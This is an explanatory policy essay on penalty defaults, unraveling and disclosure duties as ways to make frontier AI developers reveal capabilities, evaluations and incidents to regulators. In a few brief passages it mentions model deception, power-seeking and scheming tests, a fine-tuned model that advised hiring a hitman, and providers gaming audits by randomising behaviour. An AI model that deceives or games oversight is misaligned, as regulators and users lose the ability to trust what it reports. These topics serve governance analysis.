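# Information-Forcing Rules and Disclosure Duties for Frontier AI Developers

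## The information gap between AI developers and regulators

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, know much more about those models than the governments that oversee them. A developer has its test results, records of how staff use a model, and logs of what went wrong, while a regulator has what the developer publishes or hands over, plus what outsiders can learn by using the released product. Information-forcing rules are one legal response to this kind of imbalance. They give the party that knows more an incentive to reveal what it knows. Lawyers developed the idea for contracts and then for environmental law, well before frontier models existed.

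Regulators in every industry face some version of this information gap. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) explains that an agency needs to know how large a hazard is, what causes it and what the possible remedies would cost to write a sensible rule, and that the best source is often the firm it regulates. When Firestone tyres began to blow out on American roads, the car-safety agency had to work out how far heat, low pressure, the tyre's design or the vehicle's design was responsible. Firms volunteer the facts that help them and hold back the rest. One reason, according to *Securing Truth for Power* (by the same authors), is that a firm can't take a disclosure back, and a regulator can use it to regulate the whole sector.

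The gap is wider with AI. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) compares frontier models with cars and medical devices. A regulator can buy a car, take it apart and test it, and can use published physics and engineering to predict how it will perform. University and government researchers cannot rebuild a frontier model to experiment on it, and no settled science yet predicts what a larger one will do. Patents also used to help, because inventors must publish how an invention works to get one, but AI companies rely heavily on trade secrecy. Hadfield concludes that governments know largely what the companies have chosen to tell them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) records that some developers have promised the UK government early access to models for testing, though they did so voluntarily.

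Regulators have the least insight into models that only a company's own staff use, because these models don't generate the user complaints, press reports and independent tests that provide information about released ones. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request, and may let a system edit company code or start training runs. They describe a circular problem in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) identifies a similar problem in law. Tax and drug authorities can demand confidential records because lawmakers have already decided what firms must do, which determines what the government is entitled to see. Governments had mostly not made that decision for AI. California and New York have since enacted frontier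 AI laws, so the problem can be overcome, though lawmakers have to guess what information to require first.

### Capabilities, evaluations and incidents

Most of the information a regulator might want concerns capabilities, evaluations or incidents, and Kolt and colleagues list in some detail what each category would contain.

Capability information concerns what a model can do. It includes skills that serve both attackers and defenders, such as finding software vulnerabilities or working with pathogens, as well as signs of deception, long-term planning or power-seeking. For example, Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said by January 2026 that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. That figure comes from the company itself, and a regulator would want to know whether it is true and how much of the work the model can do unaided.

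Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The category includes tests run before and after release, by the developer's own staff or by outsiders, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Kolt and colleagues also propose that developers keep the underlying code and data. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, provides for tests of "scheming behavior" and of scenarios in which humans lose control of a system. It helps to distinguish capabilities from evaluations, because a low score alone does not show whether the model cannot do the task or the test was too weak to bring the ability out.

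Incidents are things that have gone wrong, such as deaths, serious injuries, damage to infrastructure and security breaches. Hadfield notes that plaintiffs in the United States have brought wrongful-death suits against chatbot companies over the suicides of young people. Those cases became public because people outside the companies suffered the harm and went to court. Kolt and colleagues also include near misses, in which no harm occurred. A near miss leaves no victim to sue, so if the developer doesn't disclose it, regulators may have nobody else to ask.

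The information gap between developers and regulators is only part of the problem, because no one, including the developer, yet knows some of what a regulator needs to know. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the unpredictable emergence of dangerous capabilities, which can also go undetected, among the field's basic difficulties. Hadfield gives an example in which researchers further trained a publicly available model on insecure computer code. The model wrote insecure code, but it also began advising users with marital complaints to hire a hitman.

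### Default rules, verifiable facts, separation and pooling

The theory of information-forcing began in contract law. Contracts never cover everything, so courts need rules to fill the gaps. A default rule fills a gap unless the parties agree otherwise. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) gives the example of price. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in the United States, a buyer and seller who don't set a price are held to a reasonable price at the time of delivery, but they are free to agree on a different one. A mandatory, or "immutable", rule applies whatever the parties agree. For example, a worker who accepts less than the minimum wage can still claim the difference.

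Private information is what one side knows and the other does not. Some of it is verifiable, meaning that the other side or a court can check it once someone discloses it. An employer can verify a job applicant's degree by calling the university, but can't check at the interview whether she stays calm under pressure, as she claims. Verifiability depends partly on access. An inspector who can rerun a test on the same model can easily confirm the developer's score, while anyone without that access must largely take the developer's word for it.

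Different kinds of people or firms separate when they behave differently and so reveal what they are, and pool when they all behave alike, which reveals nothing. Suppose a removal company owes customers only a small sum for anything it breaks. The owner of a grand piano pays for more cover and a student with six boxes of paperbacks does not, so the company learns which job needs the careful crew without asking. If everybody took the standard terms at the standard price, it would learn nothing. Craswell (1998), in *Contract Law*, describes this mechanism for buyers who stand to lose different amounts when a seller fails to perform, but cautions that a mass-market seller that cannot adjust its product or price for individual buyers may gain nothing from learning which ones have most at stake.

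Regulators also want rules that keep non-compliant AI providers out of a market without shutting out compliant ones. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) examines when this is possible, given that the regulator sees only a finite sample of each system's behaviour. Some attractive standards fail to do this. For instance, a provider can game a requirement on its system's accuracy for the worst-served group of users by randomising the system's behaviour, so non-compliant providers can pass alongside compliant ones.

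### Four ways to obtain private information

A government that wants information held by a firm can require the firm to disclose it, put the firm at a disadvantage for withholding it, reward disclosure, or get the information from someone else.

The most familiar information-forcing rule is a disclosure duty, which orders a firm to reveal specified facts and penalizes silence or falsehood. British financial firms must report breaches of the senior managers' conduct rules to the Financial Conduct Authority, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). Such duties are weak when the penalty is small compared with the risks of disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) explains why a developer might not fully comply with California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A breach would probably bring a civil penalty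 of up to $2,500 per violation, while full disclosure could expose the company to copyright or privacy claims worth far more. The developer may therefore decide to disclose little and risk the penalty.

A rule can also draw out information by putting those who stay silent on worse terms. Many car parks, for example, charge the full-day rate to a driver without a ticket. The operator doesn't know when each driver arrived, but a driver who came an hour ago has good reason to produce the ticket and pay for one hour. Drivers who say nothing break no rule, but they pay the full-day rate. The contract scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term "penalty default" for contract defaults that at least one party does not want, set so that this party reveals information to escape them. (The usual, and disputed, example is the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale*.) *Information-Forcing Environmental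 Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) applied the idea to regulation. In Karkkainen's version, the law sets a harsh baseline, and a firm can replace it by winning the regulator's approval for an alternative, ideally one that protects the public at least as well.

Lawmakers and regulators can also reward disclosure instead of penalising silence. One British regulator says in its enforcement policy that it will take self-reporting into account when it decides how to respond to a failure. Kolt and colleagues propose a reward in kind, under which only developers that contribute safety information would receive what other developers contribute. A reward for disclosure and a penalty for silence can create the same financial incentive, because the incentive depends on the difference between a firm's position if it discloses and its position if it doesn't. However, a reward alone leaves a silent firm where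 ordinary law would have left it, while a penalty default puts that firm in a position that lawmakers have deliberately made unfavourable.

The last way for regulators to get information is to bypass the firm's management. Auditors can inspect the firm, outside researchers can test its models, and employees can report what they know. Anderljung and colleagues list whistleblower protection, along with disclosure regimes and monitoring, as a way to give regulators visibility into AI development, and separately recommend that outside experts scrutinise models. Employees are particularly important because, as Hadfield observes, the only people who might know the answers to some open questions about AI risk owe their companies secrecy.

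Of these four, only making silence unattractive is a penalty default in the strict sense, and only if silence remains lawful. A fine for failing to report also discourages silence, but it doesn't qualify because a firm that pays it has broken the law.

Writers do not keep to this distinction. Boardman notes that penalty defaults are also called information-forcing defaults, which is the narrow use. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* defines information-forcing regulation as any regulation that mandates the generation and disclosure of information without imposing a further regulatory burden based on what the information shows. That definition covers factory reports of toxic releases but not the documents a firm files to get a permit, because the regulator's decision depends on those documents. This is nearly the opposite of Karkkainen's sense, in which a firm discloses information only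 to get the regulator to relax the baseline. It is sensible to use "information-forcing rule" for any rule whose incentives lead the better-informed party to reveal what it knows, and to keep "penalty default" for defaults that the informed party can escape by disclosing. Audits and whistleblowing fit even the wider term loosely, though a firm that expects exposure may well choose to disclose first.

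### Three questions to ask of any such rule

A disclosure rule raises three separate questions: whether it makes the firm share what it knows, whether it makes the firm find out what it doesn't know, and whether the regulator can trust and use the information it receives. A rule can succeed on any one of these and fail on the others, and much of the confusion about AI disclosure comes from treating them as the same question.

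The parking ticket and the $2,500 penalty both concern a firm's incentive to disclose what it knows, but a firm can truthfully report everything it knows and still know very little. A developer that never tests whether its model can break into computer networks, for example, has no worrying result to report, and a duty to report known dangers does not require it to look for one. Under Hadfield's proposal for a national register of frontier models, developers would disclose the tests they have run and the risks they know of, but would not have to run any particular test. Karkkainen, by contrast, claims that a harsh baseline can push firms to investigate as well as disclose, because they need evidence to win approval for something milder.

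Whether a disclosure can be trusted and used depends on the regulator as much as on the firm. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares AI companies with banks, which tend to game their supervisors' stress tests, and expects that AI companies could have considerable room to shape what they share. Even an honest report is wasted if the regulator cannot understand it or act on it. Kolt and colleagues want any government body that receives safety reports to be able to keep them secure, understand them technically, and act on them with legal authority and some independence. They expect that building this capacity will take significant time and talent. The volume of disclosure can also be a problem. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* judges that decades of environmental disclosure rules have produced "too much of the wrong kind of information".

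## How penalty defaults work in contract law

Scholars drew the theory of penalty defaults from *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case decided in 1854. A miller hired a carrier to transport a crankshaft that his mill needed to run. The carrier was late, and the miller sued for the profits he lost while the mill stood idle. The court held that whoever breaks a contract owes the losses that ordinarily follow from such a breach, plus any others that one could reasonably suppose to have been "in the contemplation of both parties, at the time they made the contract". It refused to award the lost profits because it thought the carrier couldn't reasonably have foreseen them.

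This foreseeability limit is a default rule, so a miller who expects to lose money for every day of delay can tell the carrier beforehand and ask it to accept liability for the full amount. The carrier can then take more care and charge a higher price. Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, explains that economists are concerned less with whether a limit on damages is sensible in itself than with who should have to speak up. Under the limit, the few customers who stand to lose an unusual amount have to ask for more cover, whereas without it everybody else would have to ask for less or pay for cover and care that their packages don't need.

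It is not entirely clear what the case limits. The court may have meant to bar every customer from recovering a kind of loss, such as lost profits. In most economic models, the rule instead caps the amount, so a carrier who has heard of nothing unusual owes only what an ordinary customer would lose.

### Gaps that save money and gaps that hide something

Courts were traditionally advised to fill a gap in a contract with the term the parties would have written if they had known all the facts and considered the issue. This saves parties the cost of writing terms for unlikely events. *Contractual Incompleteness* (Katz 2005) gives the example of two firms whose lawyers would charge $500 to write a clause about a cyber-attack that shuts down electronic payments. If the attack happens and the contract doesn't cover it, the firms will spend $500,000 on litigation. They should still leave the clause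 out if the chance of an attack is below one in a thousand. Neither firm is hiding anything, and a court that later supplies a sensible term helps both.

In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner pointed out another reason contracts have gaps. Sometimes one party knows that the contract is silent on a point but doesn't raise it, because doing so would reveal information it would rather keep private. Suppose the law made carriers liable for every loss. A miller with a great deal at stake would then do best to say nothing, since he would get full cover at the price ordinary customers pay. He wouldn't ask for a clause on liability even if it cost almost nothing to write.

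The traditional test fails here. Adler points out that a fully informed miller and carrier would have agreed on full liability, because liability gives the carrier a reason to take proper care. A court that supplies that term therefore rewards customers for hiding that they need this care. Ayres and Gertner proposed penalty defaults for cases like this.

They also doubted the traditional test in cases where nobody is hiding anything. Craswell reports that they showed the rule most people want is not always the cheapest default, because contracting around a rule is harder for some people than for others. Suppose that 60 pairs of businesses prefer one rule and could write it into their contracts for $1 each, while 40 pairs prefer another and could do the same for $10 each. A default that suits the majority would cost the minority $400 in drafting, while one that suits the minority would cost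 the majority only $60.

A court needs to know why a contract has a gap before it can fill it well. Ben-Shahar (2004), in *'Agreeing to Disagree'*, gives the example of a lease that omits the rent, when similar properties rent for $3,000 to $5,000 a month. If the parties only wanted to avoid the trouble of specifying a rent, the court should choose a typical one, perhaps $4,000. If the landlord drafted the lease and could easily have included a figure, a penalty default would set the rent at $3,000, which would teach landlords to include one. But the parties may have left the rent "to be agreed" because they couldn't agree on one. In that case, Ben-Shahar would let each side enforce the lease only at the rent that favors the other, so the tenant could enforce it at $5,000 and the landlord at $3,000. A penalty default would achieve little here, because both parties already know what they disagree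 about.

### Whom the default should penalise

A penalty default should fall on the party that knows more, since only that party can disclose the missing information. That information can be about the law as well as about the goods or the customer. Craswell describes a seller who knows that the law gives buyers very little when a product fails, and a buyer who believes it gives them a lot. The seller has no reason to correct the mistake, and the buyer may go without insurance because of it. If the default were a large payment, a seller who wanted to pay less would have to say so in the contract, where the buyer could read it. For the same reason, Ayres and Gertner suggested setting some defaults against estate agents, who know the rules, rather than homeowners, who mostly don't.

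It isn't always clear which party knows more. Lawmakers can decide this in advance for a whole class of contracts, which is simple but sometimes wrong, or leave courts to decide it case by case, which makes the outcome hard to predict. Craswell adds that both parties may overlook the default and end up with a term that lawmakers chose because it was unattractive.

Ayres and Gertner's best-known example besides *Hadley* is a default that penalises both sides. American courts will fill in a missing price, but they generally won't enforce a contract for the sale of goods that states no quantity. A buyer and seller can easily write "400 tonnes". A court working out the figure years later could not consult market quotations, as it could for the price, and the public would pay for much of the effort. Refusing to enforce the contract pushes the parties to state the quantity. This informs the court,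 since the buyer and seller both knew the quantity they had in mind. Courts have treated other vague terms the same way. Ben-Shahar cites a 1916 New York case in which an employer had promised a worker "a fair share" of the profits, and the court held the promise too indefinite to enforce.

### A worked example

To check the argument with numbers, suppose many carriers compete, so their prices just cover their costs, and everyone is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average costs. Of every 100 shippers, 80 lose 100 if a package is late and 20 lose 1,000. Packages are late 10% of the time, but a carrier can cut this to 5% by spending 30 on extra care. Carriers can't tell the two kinds of shipper apart, and shippers can't watch what carriers do, so a carrier takes extra care only if this saves it more in damages than the care costs. To change the default, a shipper must spend *c* on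 explaining her situation and agreeing a different term.

Extra care saves a high-loss shipper 5% of 1,000, or 50, so it is worth buying for 30. It saves a low-loss shipper only 5. Ideally, then, the carriers would take extra care with one package in five, and they need to know which one. (The figures leave out the ordinary cost of carriage, which is the same for everybody.)

Under full liability, if every shipper stays silent, the average loss from a delay is 280, and a carrier expects to pay 10% of that, or 28, per package. Extra care would save it 14 but cost 30, so it takes no extra care and charges everyone 28. A low-loss shipper can do better by agreeing to cap the carrier's liability at 100. That lowers her price to 10, but she also pays *c*. If *c* is 5, she spends 15 instead of 28, so she speaks. Carriers then conclude that anyone who stays silent has 1,000 at stake, a simple case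 of what economists call unraveling. They take extra care with the silent shippers' packages and charge 80, made up of 50 in expected damages and 30 for the care. A high-loss shipper who pretended to be a low-loss one would pay 15 and bear 90 in expected uncompensated losses, for a total of 105. She prefers to stay silent and pay 80, so the two types separate.

Under the *Hadley* rule, a carrier owes at most 100 unless the shipper has arranged more cover. Shippers who stay silent pay 10. A low-loss shipper has no further costs, but a high-loss shipper also bears 90 in uncovered losses, so silence costs her 100 in total. If she speaks, she pays 80 plus *c*, which is 85 when *c* is 5. She therefore speaks, and the carrier can again tell the two types apart.

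When *c* is 5, shippers disclose the information under both rules, but 80 of every 100 must pay to speak under full liability and only 20 under the *Hadley* rule of limited liability. So the average cost of speaking is 4 per package under full liability and 1 under the *Hadley* rule.

The result changes when *c* is 19. Under full liability, a low-loss shipper would pay 29 to identify herself, which is more than the 28 she pays by staying silent. All the shippers can therefore stay silent, because no one gains by speaking first, and the high-loss packages then never get the extra care. Under limited liability, a high-loss shipper speaks because doing so costs her 99, while staying silent costs her 100.

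| Default rule | Cost of speaking | Who speaks | Average spent on speaking | Extra care for high-loss packages | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 5 | Low-loss shippers | 4 | Yes | 28 |
| Limited liability | 5 | High-loss shippers | 1 | Yes | 25 |
| Full liability | 19 | Nobody | 0 | No | 28 |
| Limited liability | 19 | High-loss shippers | 3.80 | Yes | 27.80 |

The last column adds up the carriers' prices, the cost of speaking and any losses that shippers bear themselves. When *c* is 5, full liability costs 28 per package, the same as when nobody speaks, because the low-loss shippers spend as much on identifying themselves as the extra care is worth. When *c* is 19, the penalty default draws out the information but makes the shippers only 0.20 better off on average.

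The choice of default affects whether shippers reveal their type only for some values of *c*, the cost of speaking. Below 18, high-loss and low-loss shippers separate under either rule, and the default only determines which of them pays to speak. Between 18 and 20, limited liability guarantees separation and full liability does not. Full liability can produce separation in this range if carriers assume that any silent shipper has 1,000 at stake, but low-loss shippers would then spend heavily on speaking. Above 20, limited liability no longer separates the types, because speaking costs a high-loss shipper more than the extra care is worth to her.

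That range is narrow because high-loss shippers are fairly common in the example. If only 5% of shippers had 1,000 at stake, the price for silent shippers under full liability would fall to 14.50, and low-loss shippers would speak only if doing so cost them less than 4.50. The range would then run from 4.50 to 20. So the *Hadley* rule does most to bring out information when few people have something to reveal. If 80% of shippers stood to lose 1,000, full liability would be the cheaper default, because fewer people would have to speak.

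### Why informed parties may stay silent

Lucian Bebchuk and Steven Shavell's 1991 formal model of the *Hadley* rule focused on what they called communication costs. Adler reports two of their results. If communicating costs so much that no shipper will disclose a package's value under either rule, full liability is better, because carriers then base their precautions on what the packages are worth rather than on a cap. Limited liability can also be the worse rule when it does lead shippers to disclose, because those with high potential losses may spend more on communicating than everyone together gains from it.

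Both results appear in the example if extra care costs 12 instead of 30. Under full liability with every shipper silent, extra care reduces a carrier's expected liability by 14, so carriers take it for all packages and charge 26. Under limited liability, if speaking costs 40, no one speaks. Carriers then take no extra care, since with a cap of 100 it would reduce their expected liability by only 5, and the average cost is 28. If speaking costs 35, high-loss shippers speak because their total cost is then 97, compared with 100 if they stay silent. The average cost is 27.40, which is still more than 26. Each high-loss shipper speaks to save herself 3 and does not consider that under full liability carriers would take extra care of her package without being told.

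Jason Johnston raised a different problem in 1990. The example assumes that carriers compete, so a shipper who reveals that she has a lot at stake pays only for the extra care and cover. A carrier without rivals could charge her more just because it knows she needs the service. If *c* is 5, a high-loss shipper gains 15 by speaking up, so she will keep quiet and accept the cap if she expects the carrier to add 16 to its price in response. Katz summarises Johnston's result as showing that penalty defaults are inefficient when the informed party lacks bargaining power and neither side can turn to anyone else. More generally, Katz says, the owner of a valuable enough secret will accept the penalty to keep it.

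Johnston's objection depends on market power, but Adler showed that people may stay silent even when carriers compete and disclosure is free. In the standard model, a breach always causes the same loss, whereas real losses depend on chance. Adler notes that if a mechanic had been working on the mill while the crankshaft was in transit, the cost of the delay would have depended on whether he succeeded. A high-risk customer may therefore be more likely than others to suffer any loss at all, including the ordinary losses that the default covers. If she discloses her risk, the carrier learns that she is more expensive to serve even within the cap. As long as she stays silent, low-risk customers cover part of that extra cost.

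The earlier example, with extra care priced at 30, shows how this can defeat a penalty default. Suppose that speaking is free and that high-loss shippers lose 700 from every delay. If low-loss shippers lose 100 from every delay, a high-loss shipper who stays silent pays 10 and bears 60 in uncovered losses, for a total of 70. Her total would be 65 if she spoke, so she speaks. Now suppose that low-loss shippers lose 100 from only one delay in ten. A carrier then expects to pay 1 on each of their packages and 10 on each high-loss package, so the price for shippers who stay silent falls to 2.80. The high-loss shipper's total from staying silent falls to 62.80, which is less than the 65 she would bear if she spoke. She therefore stays silent, and her package goes without extra care that would have been worth buying.

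Adler thinks this makes lawmakers' task very hard, because they would have to know how large the hidden subsidy is. That depends on the full range of losses each type might suffer, which lawmakers may have no way to find out. Some high-loss shippers may also disclose while others stay silent. Each one who discloses makes the silent group look safer, which lowers the price charged to silent shippers and makes silence more attractive to those who remain.

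One remedy would be a fixed payment for every late package, equal to a low-loss shipper's average loss, which is 10 in the last example. The high-loss shipper would then collect no more than other silent shippers, so silence would again cost her 70 and she would disclose that her losses are high. But the payment would also go to people who have lost nothing, and Adler expects some of them to invent claims. A customer who would gain more from the payment than from delivery might also demand money before releasing the carrier from a contract that no longer made sense.

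Adler then extends the argument from people who may suffer a large loss to people who may cause one, such as a business partner that is likely to break its promises and leave the damages unpaid. In theory, a default that such a partner dislikes should expose it, but Adler writes that "one likely to injure others would not freely confess this trait". This version of the problem is probably more important for regulatory penalty defaults, where the hidden fact is often a danger to other people.

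Ayres and Gertner replied to Adler in the same issue of the law review, as did Bebchuk and Shavell. In *Hadley reprise*, Adler writes that both pairs accepted that informed parties with market power can still hide their information by pooling on a penalty default, but denied that this is inevitable or even necessarily common. Adler agreed. The remaining question is how much people gain from hiding information in a given market, which is a factual matter that can't be settled with the models.

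Insurance shows another way a penalty can be weakened. Courts read an ambiguous policy against the insurer that wrote it, which should encourage insurers to write clearly. Boardman finds the incentive weak because insurers don't mind a penalty that falls equally on their competitors and that policyholders end up paying for. Unlike the shipper who stays silent and bears the loss, an insurer can keep its vague wording and pass the cost on. Boardman expects similar trouble with other standard-form consumer contracts.

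### Whether contract law contains any penalty defaults

The objections so far concern whether penalty defaults work, but *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (Posner 2006) denies that any exist. The *Hadley* rule shows why this claim is hard to disprove with examples. The cap penalises the 20% of shippers who have most at stake, but the other 80% would choose it because they would rather pay 10 than 28. A court that asks what this miller and this carrier would have agreed arrives at full liability, while a court that asks what most customers want arrives at the cap without considering information. The cap can therefore be explained either as a penalty default or as the term most customers want.

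The refusal to enforce a contract with no stated quantity looks like a better example, because two parties who signed a sale contract presumably both wanted a sale. On Craswell's account, this refusal is a default rule because it settles what the parties owe each other (nothing) when they have not settled it themselves. That answers the possible objection that a court which refuses to enforce a contract isn't filling a gap. Boardman also thinks the rule on ambiguous insurance policies fits the description of a penalty default very well, though she thinks it makes a poor one.

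In *Ya-Huh*, Ayres (2006) replied to Maskin and Posner that penalty defaults exist and that the law should have them. Maskin's *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules* had set aside what the law does and examined whether there is any theoretical case for such rules. Ayres read it as claiming that they are inefficient. Posner had already argued in 2003 that the economic analysis of contracts had failed by its own standards. Ayres disagreed at the time, calling it a straw man to suggest that the leading scholars were trying to predict what the law says, when they were really interested in what it should say.

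Posner's objection is less troubling than Adler's or Johnston's for someone designing a new rule, because a legislature can adopt a penalty default whether or not Victorian judges ever did. But the legislature can't assume that the informed party will disclose what it knows.

### When a penalty default reveals information

The shipper example takes two further requirements for granted. The first is a usable way to opt out of the default. In *Regulating Opt Out*, Ayres (2012) calls the legal conditions for displacing a default "altering rules" and argues that lawmakers should weigh the burden of meeting those conditions against the mistakes that people will make. If telling the clerk at the counter is enough, opting out is easy, but the clerk may forget to pass the message on and the carrier may later deny having heard it. A signed form avoids that dispute, but some shippers who need the extra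 cover will never fill one in.

The listener must also be able to believe the statement. A shipper who says she has 1,000 at stake has to pay 80 instead of 10. The higher price makes her claim credible, because nobody with an ordinary package would make it falsely. If a statement brings a benefit and no added burden, everybody will make it, so the listener needs a way to check it.

Putting these together with the objections above, a penalty default can be expected to reveal information when the following conditions hold.

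1. The gap exists because one party is keeping something back, and lawmakers can tell which party that is.
2. The default hurts parties with something to reveal much more than it hurts the others, so that the two groups behave differently.
3. The silent party bears the penalty itself and can't pass it on to customers or leave it unpaid.
4. Speaking costs the informed party less than it saves by escaping the default.
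5. Whoever receives the information can't use it to take away what the speaker gained by revealing it.
6. Hiding among safer parties is worth less to the informed party than escaping the penalty.
7. The informed party knows about the default and has a workable way to replace it.
8. The listener can believe the statement, either because a false one would cost the speaker more than it gained or because someone can check it.

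## Why voluntary disclosure leaves gaps

A penalty default penalizes silence by law. Markets can sometimes penalize it on their own, as in the shipping example, where carriers under full liability concluded that anyone who stayed silent had 1,000 at stake. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a classic account of this process, known as unraveling, in 1981. If unraveling worked for frontier AI, developers would publish their test results without being told to, and governments would not need a disclosure duty.

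### How silence unravels

Suppose five firms sell products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free. Buyers know the range but not which firm is which, and they pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every firm stays silent, buyers pay the average, 3. The best firm can earn more by proving its quality and charging 5. Buyers then know that the remaining four products are worth only 2.5 on average, so the firm with quality 4 has a reason to disclose too.

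| Firms still silent | Price of a silent firm's product | Best silent firm's gain from disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The worst firm gains nothing by disclosing, but buyers can infer its quality from its silence. The other firms disclose, even if they aren't honest by nature, because they don't want buyers to group them with worse firms. By this logic, an AI developer that published nothing about whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon would look like the developer with the worst results.

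### What stops the unraveling

The argument needs disclosure to be free, or close to it. Boyan Jovanovic worked out in 1982 what happens when it isn't. Suppose that proving quality costs 1.2. The two best firms still disclose, and keep 3.8 and 2.8 after paying for the proof. The other three are worth 2 on average, and the firm with quality 3 would keep only 1.8 if it disclosed, so it stays silent and the process stops there. Buyers can't tell this middling firm from the worst one. (If they had expected only the bottom two to stay silent, they would have paid 1.5 for silence and the middling firm would have disclosed after all, so the outcome depends partly on what people expect.)

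The main risk to an AI developer in publishing a report is how other people will use it. Rivals can copy a method, and plaintiffs can use an admission in court. Copyright claims over training data are one such risk. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion.

Even when disclosure is costly, all firms may still disclose if the worst outcomes are bad enough, as Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs*. In the example, suppose that the worst product costs its buyer 20 instead of being worth 1. Nobody would then buy from a silent firm, and even the firm with quality 2 would pay 1.2 to prove that it wasn't the dangerous one. Fear of a catastrophe may not push AI developers to disclose in the same way, because the result depends on the buyer being the person who loses the 20.

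Buyers also need to know that the firm has the information. Ronald Dye's 1985 model covers firms that may have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. Suppose half of all firms have tested their products. Of every 100 firms, 50 have no result to show, and their products are worth 3 on average. Another 20 have tested and found a quality of 1 or 2. If these 70 firms all stay silent, their products are worth about 2.57 on average, so the firms with bad results do better by staying silent than by disclosing. Tested firms with a quality of 3 or more still disclose.

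This applies closely to AI, because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run. It also means a developer can keep its excuse for silence by not running tests that might produce worrying results.

Bertomeu and his co-authors treat Jovanovic's and Dye's problems as one. In their model, each firm has a disclosure cost that only it knows, and a firm without evidence has an infinite cost. When a firm says nothing, an outsider can't tell whether the results were bad, the lawyers were worried about disclosing them, or nobody ran the test.

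The third requirement is that buyers can check a firm's claims. Otherwise, every firm would claim a quality of 5 and buyers would go back to paying 3. Customers can check some claims about a released AI model by using it, but they can't check how hard the developer's testers tried to make it misbehave. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing.

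A developer can also mislead people without making a false claim. If it has run 20 tests, it can publish only the 10 that make it look good. Unraveling would force it to disclose the other 10 only if the audience knew it had run them.

Finally, buyers have to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their decisions. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and the senders who withheld more were acting on those beliefs.

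Food labels are a real-world example. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, review studies in which producers of healthier foods often labelled them voluntarily and producers of less healthy ones often didn't. Mandatory labels then changed what people bought. If shoppers had already taken a missing label as a sign that a food was less healthy, they would have learned much less from the mandatory one.

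### An experiment with hidden AI quality

Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment on how people choose between AI systems when they can't observe quality. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, a participant could answer alone or hand the question to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or "lemons", 15% of the time. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, and a wrong one earned nothing. The ten systems changed after every decision, so participants couldn't find a good one and keep using it.

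The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were lemons (three, six or nine) and how much participants were told about each system. Participants did not know the number of lemons. Some saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. That score was only partly informative, because every good system had a high score but so did a third of the lemons. A smaller group of 30 people, who faced nine lemons, saw the accuracy score and also a score for the quality of the data behind each system, which let them identify the good one with certainty.

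People who saw only names learned little about how common lemons were, even after 30 rounds of feedback. When lemons were rare, they overestimated the number and used AI too little. When lemons were common, they underestimated the number and used AI too much.

The accuracy score didn't change how often people used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. With three lemons in the pool, it raised earnings by 36.4 coins per set of ten decisions, or a little over one extra correct answer. The gain was 23.8 coins with six lemons and 8 coins with nine, which is too small to distinguish from chance. In that last case, a participant who considered only high-scoring systems would still have faced three lemons and one good system.

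People earned 91.4 more coins with full information than with none, or about three more correct answers in ten. Yet they used AI for only 57.7% of their decisions, even when they could see which system was right 90% of the time.

So partial disclosure can help buyers a lot, but it helps least in a market full of bad products. The experiment can't show whether firms would disclose voluntarily, because the researchers decided what participants saw. The setting also favoured disclosure, because participants bore the consequences of their own mistakes and learned straight away whether they had made one. Neither is true of someone who buys a model that might later help a stranger attack a power grid.

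### When customers don't bear the risk

All of these models assume that the audience cares about the hidden quality and can penalize the firm for hiding it. For the most serious AI risks, this is the most important assumption, and it mostly does not hold.

A hospital that buys an AI model to summarise patient records has good reason to ask how accurate it is, and to distrust a developer that won't answer, because the hospital suffers if the summaries are wrong. If somebody else uses the same model to design a pathogen, the harm falls on the public. The hospital's staff and patients are part of that public, but if the hospital alone refused to buy the model, it would lose a useful product and hardly change the risk. Most of the people who would be harmed are not customers, so they can't put pressure on the developer by taking their business elsewhere.

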